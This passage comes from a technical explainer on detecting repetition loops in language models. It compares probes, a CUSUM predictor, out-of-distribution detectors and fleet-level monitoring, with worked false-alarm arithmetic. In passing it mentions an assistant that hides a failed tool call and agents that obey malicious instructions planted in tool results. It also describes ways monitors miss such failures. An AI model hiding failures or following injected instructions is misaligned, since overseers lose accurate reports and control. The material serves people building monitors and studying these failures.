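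The adapted probes held up better on average, but one of Llama's warned early on 95% of the loops from programming problems and only 2% of those from medical questions. Apertus's adapted probes warned ahead of nearly all its loops, but there were only 24 loops, 23 of them from programming problems. An operator therefore can't assume that a probe that warns on one kind of task will warn on another.

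### Do the probes just measure length?

De Negri and colleagues point out that loops in Apertus and Llama usually begin after a healthy response would have ended. A probe could therefore score well partly by detecting the response's length.

Their results are enough to check how large this advantage is. The delay of the length rule's alarm shows when the median loop began. The random alarms go off predictably more often in longer responses, so they give a rough idea of how long healthy responses are.

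| | Median onset | Approximate average length of a healthy response |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | token 820 | 550 tokens |
| Llama | token 1,138 | 600 tokens |
| Mistral | token 408 | 470 tokens |

Length is a useful clue in the two models where the probes warned early, but of little use in Mistral, where the probes mostly didn't. On the new prompts, Llama's loops began much sooner, at a median of token 334, and its early-warning rate fell by two-thirds. One would expect both patterns if the probes depend on length.

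But they have other possible explanations. An early onset leaves less time for any alarm, though Mistral's early-warning rate fell even as its loops began later on the new prompts (at a median of token 528) than on the old ones. Long before a loop began, the adapted Apertus probes flagged more of the looping response than they did of healthy responses at any of the first 2,048 positions, so length can't account for all of their flags. In Llama, healthy responses reached the same level once they ran long enough.

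None of the researchers' untrained rules raises an alarm at a fixed token count. Testing one would help to show whether the probes give better early warning than a simple token counter. The researchers could set the alarm at the length that only 5% of healthy responses exceed and compare its early-warning rate with that of the probes.

The other large gap is that the study labels requested repetition, enumerations and long searches as healthy but doesn't report how often they raise false alarms. If 2% of healthy responses contained a lot of legitimate repetition and every one of them raised an alarm, the overall false-alarm rate could still be 5%, but the monitor would be useless for users who ask for tables or lists.

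Two of the study's definitions, however, make the probes look worse. It places the onset of a loop at the first token of the first cycle, before any repetition is visible. If the onset were set later, some detections would count as warnings. The study also counts a response as healthy if the model loops for a while and then stops by itself, so some of the alarms it counts as false were correct.

### LoopBench's predictor

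Duan and colleagues built a predictor for reasoning models on their LoopBench problems. It covers only statement loops, since long calculations often require repeating digits. A linear classifier gives each sentence a score $x_i$ based on the average internal activity in the model's last layer. The program then adds up the scores with the cumulative-sum method, known as CUSUM:

$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + x_i - r)$$

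Here $r$ is the average score in answers that don't loop. The sum stays near zero during ordinary sentences and grows during a run of suspicious ones. If $r$ is −1 and four sentences score −1.5, 0, 1 and 2, the sum after each sentence is 0, 1, 3 and 6. The program raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, so a brief spike doesn't trigger it.

Across eight models, the predictor raised an alarm before the repetition in 64% to 76% of looping answers. It also raised one in 24% to 34% of answers that never looped. When the alarm didn't require several sentences in a row, false alarms rose to between 40% and 62%. For the loops that the predictor caught early, the alarm came an average of 1,306 to 1,872 tokens before the repetition.

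That lead is about ten times as long as the one in PREWARN, but the two are hard to compare. PREWARN's figure is a median over all flagged loops, including those flagged late. Duan and colleagues used greedy decoding on problems designed to provoke loops, and measured the lead from the alarm to the point where the wording starts to repeat. They also found that the meaning starts to repeat before the wording does, so some of their early alarms may have come during a soft loop.

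The false-alarm rate is surprisingly high given how the threshold was set. It was the highest sum the predictor reached on 50 calibration answers without loops, multiplied by a factor between 1.2 and 1.5 tuned for each model. If the test answers had been similar, a new answer without a loop would have exceeded that highest sum, even before the multiplication, only about once in 51 times. The measured rate was more than ten times as high, so the calibration answers probably differed from the test answers in some relevant way.

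Acting on these alarms helped a little. When the program detected a loop, it inserted an instruction to conclude and give the answer. After that, 80% of the looping answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished their reasoning within 4,000 tokens if the program waited for three repetitions, and 88% if it acted on the early alarm. For the Llama version, the shares were 70% and 74%. These figures don't measure whether the answers were right.

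### Signals near the start of an answer

If an operator could detect a coming loop from a model's internal activity within the first few hundred tokens, they could stop the answer and save nearly all the computation it would have used. Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026), in *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection*, looked for such a signal in the same DeepSeek model, using 200 AIME problems and greedy decoding. In 38% of the answers, the model had not finished reasoning after 10,000 tokens. Of those answers, 6.6% were correct, compared with 90.3% of the others.

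The best of 28 probes, one for each layer, reached an AUROC of only 0.61 at token 150 when predicting which answers would not finish. Moving the probe to other positions between tokens 50 and 300 gave AUROCs between 0.56 and 0.62. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with 1 minus that value, so even an uninformative probe would score above 0.5 on average. An unfinished answer is not always a loop, but the results give little reason to expect reliable warnings this early.

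Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much earlier signals in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, but for loops they induced deliberately. Their program, RADAR, tracks how a model divides its attention between the prompt and its own text, and estimates the probability that the reasoning has become excessive or is looping. With one set of prompts designed to cause loops, repetition began at token 2,141 on average. The estimated probability reached 0.5 at token 997 and 0.8 at token 1,677, but 0.9 only at token 2,461, after the loop had started.

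These averages include only successful attacks, so they don't show how often healthy answers reach the same levels. The program may also be detecting the type of prompt rather than an approaching loop, since its healthy examples came from ordinary exam questions and its loops came from attacks or questions with missing information. With another set of attack prompts, the probability passed 0.5 at token 75, more than 900 tokens before the repetition. Zhang and colleagues say that spontaneous loops are too rare and hard to collect for a systematic test.

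For agents that repeat actions instead of text, the fall in entropy described earlier may give a warning many turns ahead.

### How many alarms would be right?

The rarity of loops also limits how far an operator can trust an alarm. Let $b$ be the share of responses that loop, $d$ the detection rate and $a$ the false-alarm rate. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is then

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,a}$$

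The Apertus test set contains 116 loops in about 3,650 responses. The frozen probe detects nearly all of them, and a 5% false-alarm rate on the other 3,534 responses adds 177 false alarms. About 4 in 10 alarms are therefore correct (116 of 293).

Loops may be much rarer in other traffic. At one loop per 1,000 responses, 10,000 responses would contain 10 loops and produce about 500 false alarms, so about 1 alarm in 50 would be correct. The table gives the precision at other rates, assuming that the monitor detects every loop.

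| Share of responses that loop | 5% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 0.2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2% (Apertus test set) | 40% | 77% | 94% |
| 0.2% (Apertus, new prompts) | 4% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 9% | 33% |

Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.2% makes a monitor usable. If one response in 1,000 contains a loop, staff who checked every alarm would find a loop in one of every three responses they read, instead of one in 50.

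The length rule has a false-alarm rate of 0.2% on the Apertus test set, but it gives no warning before a loop starts. For the probes, a stricter threshold delays the alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, they would flag about 76 of the 116 Apertus loops before onset and raise 177 false alarms. At 1%, they would flag about 49 and raise 35 false alarms. De Negri and colleagues didn't test a threshold set for 0.2%, but the early-warning rate would presumably fall below the 43% they measured at 1%.

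On the new prompts, the frozen Apertus probe had a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, lower than its 5% threshold would suggest. That rate implies about 36 false alarms alongside the 24 loops, so 40% of its alarms would be correct. This is the same share as on the first test set, even though loops were 16 times rarer on the new prompts. But the low rate was a result of those particular prompts, and an operator can't count on it with other traffic.

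LoopBench's predictor would be far less useful where loops are rare. Duan and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of looping and healthy answers, which makes false alarms seem much less of a problem. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it caught 74% of loops early and raised false alarms on 24% of healthy answers. If only one in 1,000 answers looped, those rates would produce about 320 false alarms for every correct early warning.

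### Keeping false alarms at the chosen rate

A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on one set of data may give a different rate in use. In PREWARN, the probes' rate stayed close to 5% on similar prompts, with false alarms on 4.5% to 5.6% of healthy responses.

Gao found much larger differences in monitors that predicted a different failure, in which an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the result of a tool call. Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but, at its threshold for 5% false alarms, detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect nothing at the strict thresholds operators need, because AUROC averages over all pairs of failed and healthy cases, while a strict threshold depends only on the healthy cases that look most suspicious.

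Statistical methods can make a threshold more dependable. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes thresholds that keep a monitor's error rate within a limit either on average or with high probability. Gao gives the minimum number of independent healthy cases that a high-probability guarantee requires:

$$m \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-a)}$$

where $a$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and $\delta$ the accepted risk of exceeding it. With $\delta$ at 5%, a limit of 5% needs at least 59 healthy cases, and a limit of 0.2% needs about 1,500. PREWARN's validation set has roughly 3,500 healthy responses per model, but they answer only 364 prompts. Ten responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other, so they are worth fewer than ten independent cases. The guarantee also lapses if the traffic changes.

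The operator also has to decide whether the false-alarm rate applies to each response or to a whole task. PREWARN's 5% is per response, but an agent may write many responses during a task. If each has an independent 5% chance of raising a false alarm, a healthy task with ten responses has a 40% chance of at least one. At 0.2% per response, the chance is 2%.

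## Should a safety monitor treat loops as a warning?

An operator can act on a loop alarm without knowing why the model looped, for example by stopping a response that has become useless. Treating the alarm as a warning about unfamiliar input is harder to justify, because the operator must also infer that unfamiliar input caused the loop. Other methods test the input directly, so the operator should compare loop alarms with them.

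### Cheap to detect and costly to ignore

A program can find most loops by compressing the text or counting n-grams, without a second model or access to the monitored model's internal activity.

Loops also waste a lot of computation. In the Apertus test set of De Negri and colleagues, only 3.2% of responses looped, but each ran to 4,096 tokens, while healthy responses averaged roughly 550. The looping responses therefore contained about 20% of all generated tokens. Stopping each one where the repetition began would have saved about 16%.

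The text after a loop begins is nearly always useless, but the text before it may be sound. The Gemma 4 model that got stuck on Volans had already listed 47 constellations, mostly correctly, and the Phi-4 models often looped after reaching an answer. A program that stops a loop should therefore keep the earlier text but not treat it as verified, since false entries came before the repetition in the lists about invented artists.

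### Failures without a loop

Most failures on unfamiliar input are fluent text rather than loops. A perfect loop detector would have caught only about one in eleven of the transcripts that Whisper invented for recordings without speech. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that was trained to summarise BBC articles. When given CNN articles, it often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted".

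The same model can fail with or without looping, and a loop alarm would catch only the loops. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, put general questions to a model trained for maths problems. When asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, it calculated the percentage of states that have them and answered 30. On other questions, it repeated sentences.

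Loops also occur on familiar inputs, because of low sampling temperatures, hard problems, compressed models, long lists and software faults, so a loop alarm flags many familiar inputs. It also misses many unfamiliar inputs, because they don't cause loops.

### Likelihood and likelihood ratios

One direct test is to measure the probability a model assigns to a text. Ren and colleagues did this using the perplexity of the BBC model's summaries. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the AUROC was 0.424, slightly worse than guessing.

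The likelihood of a whole text can be a much worse signal of unfamiliar text. Zhang and colleagues used likelihoods from a Llama 2 model to distinguish newsgroup posts, which counted as familiar, from single sentences of film reviews. The AUROC was 0.008, meaning the model nearly always assigned the unfamiliar text a higher likelihood. Length is a likely reason, since the likelihood multiplies one probability per token and so shrinks as a text gets longer. With full-length film reviews, the AUROC was 0.755.

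A likelihood ratio largely removes this effect:

1. Take a base model and a version fine-tuned on the operator's own kind of text.
2. Calculate the probability that each model gives to the new text $x$.
3. Divide one by the other:

$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(x)}{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}$$

A high value means that fine-tuning did not make the text more probable, so the text is probably unlike the fine-tuning data. Suppose the base model gives each token of a ten-token text a probability of 0.20. If fine-tuning raises this to 0.25, the score is $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. If fine-tuning lowers it to 0.18, the score is about 2.9.

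With the ratio, the AUROC rose to 1.000 for both the single sentences and the full reviews. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are easy because the collections differ so much. The method also requires running two models and can only compare a text with the fine-tuning data. For a general chat model trained on much of the internet, there may be no suitable pair of models.

### Distance from familiar text

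A model's internal activity can also show whether a text is unusual. Ren and colleagues used a measure called the Mahalanobis distance:

1. Run the model on many familiar texts and average its internal activity over the tokens of each, which gives one vector per text.
2. Calculate the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction.
3. For a new text with vector $z$, compute $(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$.

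The distance is large if the new vector differs from the mean in a direction in which familiar texts vary little. A relative version subtracts the distance to general web text. It reached an AUROC of 0.958 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.828 on the articles themselves. Ren and colleagues suggest that summaries gave the better result because poor ones, with repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from good ones. The distance can therefore respond to other kinds of failure besides repetition.

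Averaging over tokens can hide what makes a text unusual. Suppose every familiar text has two tokens, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and an unfamiliar one has tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both average to (0, 0). *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaces the plain average with several learned weighted averages, which can tell such texts apart. At a threshold that flags about 5% of BBC articles, the Mahalanobis distance flagged 8% of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the new method flagged 87%. But on a translation task, the new method flagged only 25% of unfamiliar texts on average.

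Distance scores can even rank texts backwards. Suppose familiar texts lie at −3 and 3 on a line, and unfamiliar ones at 1 and 2. The unfamiliar group's centre is farther from zero, but each of its members is closer to zero than any familiar text. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) found this pattern when ordinary tweets were the familiar group and hateful tweets were the unfamiliar one. The distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, while a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features. On spam messages, another score's AUROC fell from 0.919 to 0.530 when Saghir compared only texts of similar length.

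### Trust the Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, look at a prompt's nearest neighbours instead of its distance from one centre. Their method, T3, learns only from safe prompts:

1. Collect about 40,000 ordinary requests to chatbots, and convert each into a vector with three separate text-embedding models.
2. Around each of these reference prompts, draw the smallest ball that contains its nearest neighbours.
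3. For a new prompt, check whether it falls inside any of these balls and how many. Draw a ball around the new prompt too, using other prompts under test, and check whether any reference prompts fall inside it and what share of them do.
4. This gives four numbers per embedding model, or 12 in all. A statistical model fitted only to safe prompts turns them into an anomaly score.

Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful texts and measured how many safe prompts it flagged. With the better of two statistical models on each test, the false-alarm rate was 2.0% on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets, but 45% on JailbreakBench and 81% on XSTest, which both contain harmful requests to chatbots. Older distance methods usually flagged more than 90% of safe prompts. Using T3 during text generation increased the running time by at most about 6%.

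The tweet result probably overstates how well T3 detects harm. The safe examples were requests to a chatbot, so T3 could have scored well just by distinguishing tweets from requests. It might therefore have flagged a harmless tweet too, which would count as a success for an operator who wants to find unfamiliar inputs.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model, which judges whether a conversation is safe, and tested it on seven kinds of failure absent from its training data, such as an assistant that hides a failed tool call. At a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, the guard model caught 38.8% of the failures on average. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 44.8%, and adding perplexity as well raised it to 45.7%. Every method caught less than 2%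 of the cases in which an assistant wrote insecure code.

The version that uses the Mahalanobis distance also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations translated into Swahili, because they were unfamiliar to the detector. After the researchers added 20 Swahili conversations to its familiar examples, it flagged only 7.6%.

### How loops compare

The table shows these results converted to the same form as the loop rates for Nougat and Whisper. The last column is the ratio $u/f$ from Bayes' rule, calculated for alarms instead of loops.

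| Method | Unfamiliar inputs | Share flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops in Nougat | quantum physics papers | 13.2% | 4.4% | × 3 |
| Loops in Whisper large-v3 | clips without a voice | 0.8% | 0.9% | × 0.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance (Hofmann and colleagues) | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 8% | 5% | × 1.6 |
| AP-OOD | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 87% | 5% | × 17 |
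| AP-OOD | eight translation collections | 25% | 5% | × 5 |
| T3 | offensive tweets | 95% | 2.0% | × 47 |
| T3 | JailbreakBench | 95% | 45% | × 2 |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis distance (Feng and colleagues) | harmless Swahili chats | 98% | 1% | × 98 |

The tests differ too much to rank the methods, and none of these studies ran a loop detector and a direct test of the input on the same inputs. But the best results for direct tests are far better than any measured for loops, and the poor ones are about as weak as the loop results. A direct test can also run before the model writes anything, so the program can decline the request or warn the user. A direct test is the better way to find unfamiliar inputs when an operator has a clear collection of familiar ones, such as one publisher's articles.

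### Stopping or resampling one response

A program can stop a loop without knowing its cause. Doing so is worthwhile if correct alarms save more tokens than false ones waste. Suppose the program discards each flagged response and generates a new one, which uses about 550 tokens. With the Apertus figures, catching a loop at its onset saves roughly 3,300 tokens, or about 2,700 after subtracting the new response, while a false alarm wastes about 550.

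If 3.2% of responses loop, the program saves computation as long as its false-alarm rate is below about 16%. If only 0.1% loop, the limit is about 0.5%. These limits apply only if the program catches every loop immediately and none of the new responses loop, so the real limits are lower. A program can meet a strict limit by waiting for several more repetitions, which uses few tokens when a loop would otherwise run for thousands. A missed loop does limited harm because the length limit eventually stops it.

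*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* gives a simple way to set such a threshold. Take $n$ healthy responses and count the number $k$ that a candidate threshold flags. Then choose the most sensitive threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. For a limit of 0.5%, 999 healthy responses allow four false alarms, and with fewer than 199 no threshold qualifies. The limit holds on average, provided that later traffic resembles the test data.

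A loop check may still be needed alongside a general monitor for wrong answers. The same paper tested the model's own token probabilities, which are already computed as it writes, as a warning sign on maths problems. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, they caught about half of the wrong solutions, while a separate checking model caught over 90%. This warning sign is based on the least probable token in each step. The tokens in an established loop are all highly probable, so it would tend to rate the loop as safe.

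Stopping does more harm with agents, because a run may contain hours of useful work. *CURA* (2026) describes an alarm for agents that operate a computer. The alarm adds up several warning signs and can stop a run, restart it, or pass it to someone else. When false alarms were limited to 5%, it caught 28% of failures. When it caught 61%, it also interrupted 16% of successful runs. A narrower check detects only identical calls with identical results, and the program can respond by telling the agent that it has repeated itself.

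Resampling can replace a loop with a fluent but false answer, so the program should record that the first attempt looped. Where errors would be serious, it should also notify the user.

### Sending one case to a reviewer

Human review makes sense when someone needs the output. If a transcript of a court hearing starts looping, it may lack everything said after that point, so someone has to listen to the recording regardless of what caused the loop.

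Loop detection makes less sense as a way to find unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a service produces 100,000 responses a day, 10% of its inputs are unfamiliar, and 0.1% of responses loop. If the detector catches all 100 loops and raises false alarms on 0.2% of the other responses, reviewers receive about 300 cases. If unfamiliar inputs loop three times as often as familiar ones, 25 of the 100 loops come from unfamiliar inputs. About 20 of the 200 false alarms do too, by chance. Reviewers would find about 45 unfamiliar inputs, compared with about 30 in 300 responses chosen at random.

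If a direct test performed as well as AP-OOD did on the news articles, about two-thirds of the inputs it flagged would be unfamiliar, or about 200 of 300 cases. The Swahili result suggests that once reviewers have judged a new kind of input harmless, they can prevent most later alarms about it by adding a few examples to the familiar set.

A monitor's false-alarm rate can also be low on average but high for one group of users. Gao describes a monitor that detects attacks on agents. It raised false alarms in 2.7% of harmless cases overall but in 14.3% of those involving the messaging program Slack. A loop detector would probably raise most of its false alarms on requests for tables, lists or code, so an operator should measure the rate separately for these tasks before sending users' text to reviewers. Gao also notes that the study did not measure the cost of human review, which an operator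 would need to know to decide how many false alarms to accept.

### Watching the loop rate across all traffic

Counting loops across a whole service makes better use of a weak signal. If 0.1% of 100,000 daily responses normally loop, the operator expects 100 loops a day. Chance alone makes this number vary, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.999} \approx 10$$

An alarm set at three standard deviations above the average would go off at more than 130 loops in a day, which would happen by chance about once in 600 days. If the true rate rose to 0.13%, the alarm would have a roughly even chance of going off on any one day. At 0.15%, the chance would be about 95%.

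False alarms about single responses do less harm here, because a steady number of them becomes part of the normal level. They do add random variation:

| Detector's false-alarm rate | Alarms on a normal day | Rise needed (three standard deviations) | Loop rate that produces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30 | 0.13% |
| 0.2% | 300 | 52 | 0.15% |
| 1% | 1,099 | 99 | 0.20% |
| 5% | 5,095 | 209 | 0.32% |

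In the last row, only 2% of individual alarms are correct, so they are nearly useless to a reviewer. The daily total would still show if the loop rate tripled.

These figures assume that responses loop independently. But one customer may submit thousands of similar documents, or a program may retry the same failing request. If loops came in groups of ten, the standard deviation would be about 32 instead of 10, and the rate would have to rise to nearly 0.2% to stand out. An operator should therefore estimate the normal variation from past days, comparing Mondays with Mondays if traffic follows a weekly pattern.

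A sudden rise in loops is good evidence that something has changed, but not good evidence that the inputs have changed. Suppose again that 10% of inputs are unfamiliar and loop three times as often as the rest. If their share doubled to 20%, the number of loops would rise from 100 to only about 117, which is within normal variation. The share would have to reach 28% to produce 130 loops.

Changing the model can have a much larger effect. The Qwen models that Kwon and Zou tested looped more than five times as often as the DeepSeek models when given the same short openings. A software fault that made one response in 1,000 loop would double the count in the example. After a large jump in the count, the operator should therefore first check recent changes to the model, settings and software.

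Comparing groups can narrow down the cause. If the rise in loops affects only one type of server, the hardware or its software is the likely cause. If the model still loops at its old rate on a fixed set of prompts but loops more on live traffic, the inputs may have changed, which a direct test of the inputs can check. The fixed prompts alone can't rule out a fault, since some faults affect only long or interrupted sessions.

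Slow changes are easier to miss. Some monitors automatically adjust their threshold to keep the number of alarms constant. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) points out that such a monitor also adjusts to a slowly developing fault, while its alarm rate stays exactly on target. Comparing each day only with the previous one has a similar weakness. If the loop rate grows by 1% a day, 100 loops become 101 the next day, which nobody would notice, but the rate doubles in 70 days. The operator also needs a fixed threshold and a fixed reference period.

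### When the operator suppresses loops

Repetition penalties, filters and retries can remove nearly all the loops that users would see. This helps users, but it may also hide a sign of failure from the operator. If a faulty update makes a model loop ten times as often and a filter retries every looping response, the final answers may look normal, and the only obvious trace may be a larger computing bill.

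An operator who suppresses loops with a filter or a retry can still log them. The program records that the first attempt looped, along with the model version and settings, and then discards the text. The daily count of loops remains as informative as before, and the operator doesn't have to store users' conversations.

A repetition penalty keeps the loop from forming, so there is no first attempt to record. The program can instead log how often the penalty changed the model's top choice and how long the repeated passage was at that point. This measure is less direct because a penalty such as DRY also acts on legitimate repetition, but a sudden rise would still be worth investigating. The operator could also switch the penalty off for a small share of traffic. If that share were 1% of 100,000 daily responses and 0.1% of those looped, the operator would see about one loop a day, which is too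 few to detect anything but a very large change.

Once training has removed a model's loops, there are none left to log, but other failures can remain. After Liquid AI's training, for example, some Qwen outputs still ran to the length limit. An operator who retrains a model to stop looping needs to track other signs of failure, such as the share of responses that reach the limit and the accuracy of a sample of answers. The operator also needs to record the normal levels of these signs while the old model is still available.
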